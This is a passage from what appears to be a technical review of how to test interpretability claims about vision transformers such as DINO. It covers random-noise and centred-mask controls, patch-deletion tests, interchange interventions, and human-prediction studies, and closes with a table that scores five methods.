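For the third control, the researcher runs the read-out on random noise and compares the resulting mask with the objects in real photographs. A noise mask that covers half the image has an IoU of 0.5 with any object that fills a quarter of the image and lies inside that half. White noise seems better than a blank image. When Lin and colleagues calibrated DINOv3-B with white noise, its object-discovery score rose to 68.1, and five other noise images gave almost the same result. With a plain grey image, 256 directions passed their smoothness test instead of 13, and the score reached only 60.4.

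The result to report is the gain over the best control:

$$G=\mathrm{mIoU}_{\text{model}}-\max\left(\mathrm{mIoU}_{\text{untrained}},\ \mathrm{mIoU}_{\text{centre}},\ \mathrm{mIoU}_{\text{noise}}\right)$$

If a model scores 46 and the controls score 22, 35 and 25, the gain over the best control is 11 points. Comparing the model only with the untrained network, which scores 22, would have suggested a gain of 24.

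### Testing for use

The use test combines sufficiency and deletion. The output should stay similar when the model receives only the highlighted patches and change when those patches are removed. For a model like DINO, the output is again the [CLS] vector, compared with the original by cosine similarity.

The control region should have the same area as the highlighted region and a similar shape, because forty patches scattered at random sample the whole scene, while a compact region of forty patches may miss most of it. A simple way to get one is to take the highlighted region from another photograph's map and adjust its size, which also preserves the usual bias towards the centre.

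Suppose the [CLS] vector keeps a similarity of 0.80 when the model receives only the highlighted patches, and 0.55 when it receives only the borrowed region. Suppose also that removing the highlighted patches lowers the similarity to 0.60, while removing the borrowed region lowers it to 0.90. The map then passes both the keeping and the removal halves of the test. If the borrowed region had instead given 0.78 when kept and 0.62 when removed, the result would mostly reflect how much of the photograph the model received.

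A map could still pass because the model relies on the dog and the map happens to outline it. A hand-drawn mask would then do equally well. The most informative patches are those where the map and the mask disagree. If bright patches of grass affect the output more than an equal number of dim patches on the dog, the map reflects something about the model that the dog's outline does not.

The stage at which the researcher removes the patches also matters. Removing them from the input tests a region of the photograph, while blocking them in the last attention step tests the map, because registers and other patches may already hold information from the blocked ones by then.

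### Swapping parts of the computation

The best-developed standard for testing claims about mechanism is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines mathematically. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might implement and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. If the match is right, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

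The usual change is an interchange intervention, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as taking the internal state a network computed for one input and inserting it while the network processes another. That state can be a direction spread over many neurons, so the method doesn't require each variable to have its own neuron.

For example, a researcher might propose that a classifier groups patches into objects, that [CLS] reads mainly from one group, and that the classifier outputs that group's label. To test this, the researcher uses two photographs, b and s, each with a dog on the left and a cat on the right. The model outputs "dog" for b, where [CLS] reads mainly from the left group, and "cat" for s, where it reads mainly from the right. The researcher then takes the state that supposedly holds the choice of group from the model's run on s and copies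 it into the run on b. If this explanation is right, the output for b will change to "cat".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network does what the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac1n\sum_{(b,s)}\mathbf 1\left[M_{h\leftarrow s}(b)=A_{g\leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

Here M is the network with part h replaced by its state for s, A is the algorithm with the matching variable g replaced in the same way, and n is the number of pairs. The score can be misleadingly high when many swaps should change nothing. If the account predicts a new answer in only 30 of 100 pairs, a network whose answer never changes still scores 70%. It is safer to report the 30 pairs separately, along with the effect of swapping unrelated directions of the same size.

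Recovery needs a separate test because a part can affect the output but account for little of it. Zhao's completeness test, like the circuit tests for vision models, keeps the named parts and replaces everything else with baseline values. An explanation that passes may still miss a part that matters only for rare inputs.

Benchmarks now compare methods on tests like these, though mostly for language models. *MIB* (2025) has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the parts of a network that hold a given variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on *MIB*. Its circuit track measures how much of the model's behaviour circuits of different sizes preserve, so entrants can't report only a favourable size. Its variable track checks whether changing the variable changes the model's behaviour as expected.

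In the competition, methods with non-linear components did substantially better at finding variables. That may be real progress, but a flexible method could also construct a variable that the network doesn't use, much as a flexible probe can memorise random labels. Running the same search on an untrained network would help show whether this had happened.

### Predicting new kinds of images

An account of object grouping should also predict how the model groups patches in images unlike those it was based on. Three kinds of image would distinguish grouping by object from two simpler possibilities: grouping patches that look alike and grouping patches that form one connected region.

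| New image | By appearance | By connection | By object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two touching dogs of the same breed | One group | One group | Two groups |
| One dog behind a post that splits it in two | One group | Two groups | One group |
| One dog with a zebra's coat on its front half | Two groups | One group | One group |

Each account predicts a different pattern of answers, so a model's results on all three tests would favour at most one account. Li and colleagues' images of identical cars and Tartaglini and Lepori's altered blobs partly tested this, but both studies measured a probe's answers. A stronger test would measure the model's own attention or output, for example by checking whether changing one of the touching dogs affects how the model processes the other.

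The account has to predict what the model does, even when the model is wrong. If a model treats two touching dogs as one object, an account that predicted this mistake passes the test.

### Do people predict a model better with a map?

A more direct test of understanding is whether people can predict a model's outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) distinguishes forward simulation, in which people predict the output for an input, from counterfactual simulation, in which they see one output and predict how it will change when the input changes. In its experiments with text and tabular data, people's ratings of an explanation were not a reliable guide to how much it helped them with the counterfactual task.

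*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heat maps help people predict an image classifier's answers. Over three sessions, 1,150 participants studied 15 photographs along with the classifier's answers. Some also saw heat maps, while another group saw maps that marked eye-catching areas but had nothing to do with the classifier. After each session, all participants predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs, without maps, so that a map couldn't give the answer away.

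The measure of usefulness is a ratio of two accuracies:

$$\text{Utility}=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without maps})}$$

One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by their backgrounds. After the last session, participants trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without maps. Participants given unrelated maps scored 61.4%, so the improvement did not come from simply having something extra to look at. The Grad-CAM maps helped because they showed that the classifier relied on snow and grass, which a neat outline of the animal would have hidden. Some maps also helped people predict a classifier of leaves, but none helped with a classifier that often confused two species of fox.

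Deletion scores did not predict which maps helped people. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. Someone who sees a highlighted ear can't tell whether its shape, colour or texture mattered, which is a problem when both foxes have similar ears. In support of this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike, although the correlation covers only three tasks.

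Maps can also make people trust wrong answers. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation with 950 participants. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, participants accepted 72.4% of the model's correct answers but also 67.2% of its wrong ones. In another task, participants saw maps for four possible answers and tried to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Measures of how well a map located the object, such as IoU, had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the model's answer.

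*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities in fine detail and for presenting some models' reasoning in a way that doesn't match how they work. These objections mainly concern explanations that compare an image with stored examples. They are weaker against the task with four heat maps, where each person's choice was either right or wrong.

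Other studies found similar limits. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), saliency maps helped somewhat, but people still predicted the network's output correctly only 60.7% of the time. *Why do These Match?* (2019) is especially relevant to DINO because it studied models that judge how similar two images are. Participants guessed which of two pairs a model considered the better match. On a dataset of outfits, they were less accurate with saliency maps than without them, yet every participant said the maps had helped.

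The difficulty of the task matters too. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine vision models. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. When the examples were photographs and the new images were the most extreme available, participants were right about 80% of the time. In the two models tested with slightly less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply. People seemed to have learned what a unit responded to most strongly, but much less about its usual behaviour.

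*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and chose which copy would activate a unit more. A similar test could measure whether DINO's attention maps help people understand the model. Participants would first study photographs with their maps, along with examples of how hiding different areas changed the [CLS] vector. They would then see two partly hidden copies of a new photograph, without a map, and choose the one whose vector had changed less. If they did no better than people who had studied centred blobs instead of DINO's maps, the maps would not have improved their understanding of DINO.

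### Applying the tests to five cases

The table marks the tests for DINO, DINOv2 with registers, CRATE, the same-object probe of Li and colleagues, and Vi-CD, the circuit method of Żukowska and colleagues. The position control is a centred mask for the maps and the distance between patches for the probe. A dash means the test doesn't apply to Vi-CD, because circuits don't produce masks.

| Test | DINO | DINOv2 with registers | CRATE | Same-object probe | Vi-CD circuits |
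|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: beats an untrained network | Passed | Not run | Not run | Not run | – |
| Presence: beats a position control | Not run | Not run | Not run | Passed | – |
| Presence: noise control | Passed | Failed | Not run | Not run | – |
| Use: highlighted parts carry the output | Not run | Failed | Not run | Not run | Passed |
| Mechanism: intervention with a matched control | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Passed |
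| Mechanism: predicts new kinds of images | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Mechanism: recovers a stated share | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Passed |

Some of these marks are generous. DINO passes the first test even though Caron and colleagues did not explain how they chose the best head. Its pass on the noise test is based on TokenCut, not on its attention maps.

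DINOv2's two failures occurred in different versions of the model. The noise failure occurred in the standard model without registers, and the use failure occurred in the large and giant models with registers, in Lappe and Giese's experiment. The small and base models did well in that experiment, but the experiment didn't compare the highlighted patches with other regions of equal area.

CRATE passes none of the tests because its developers reported no control scores for the masks and used the hand-drawn outlines to choose attention heads. The same-object probe clearly beat a rule based on the distance between patches. The scrambling experiment doesn't count as passing the intervention test because it had no matched control.

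Vi-CD does best, but its results concern recognising classes and misleading text, not grouping patches into objects. Żukowska and colleagues set their thresholds so that circuits would keep over 80% of the model's performance, and these circuits needed far fewer connections than random ones. Vi-CD passes on intervention because its correction for misleading text had a matched control. They also weakened a circuit for rifles in CLIP and tested the model on captions with added words related to danger. A measure of how often those words misled the model's image search fell from 11.7% to 4.9%, while its ordinary search results improved slightly.

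None of the five cases has a result from the human test. Colin and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict where DINOv2's features would appear, but not to predict the model's output from its attention maps.

### Is the bar too high?

One objection is that no current method could pass all these tests, so requiring them would rule out useful work along with weak claims. The mechanism tests are demanding. Vi-CD has to test every connection at least once, which takes a lot of computation in large models. Human studies can be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, a small network from 2014, would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

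But most of the gaps in the table would take far fewer resources to fill. A centred mask needs no model, and a noise control needs only a few extra images. Human studies of a single method can also be cheap. A *HIVE* study of Grad-CAM with 50 participants cost $70. These results are missing for DINO and CRATE more because researchers don't usually report them than because they can't afford to.

The tests a paper needs also depend on what it claims. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, recommends correlational methods, which take little compute, for finding hypotheses and stronger causal methods for definitive claims about mechanism. Similarly, a paper needs only the presence tests to claim that a model contains object outlines, but it needs the others too if it calls the model interpretable because of those outlines.

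A more serious form of the objection is that a correct explanation might fail an intervention test. Replacing part of a network's state can create combinations that never occur naturally, and according to the survey, such artifacts can distort the results. Zhao adds that some behaviours may have no compact circuit, and that an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no mechanism exists. These are good reasons to swap in states from real images, include matched controls and require an explanation to account for a stated share of the output instead of all of it. One failed intervention should therefore lower confidence in an explanation without ruling it out.

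Existing methods pass some demanding tests, as the circuit results show, and the tests can distinguish better methods from worse ones. *MIB* found clear differences among methods for finding circuits, and also found that sparse autoencoders were no better at isolating variables than the ordinary dimensions of a model's vectors. For object grouping in vision transformers, the full set of mechanism tests is probably still out of reach, so claims to understand that mechanism are premature.
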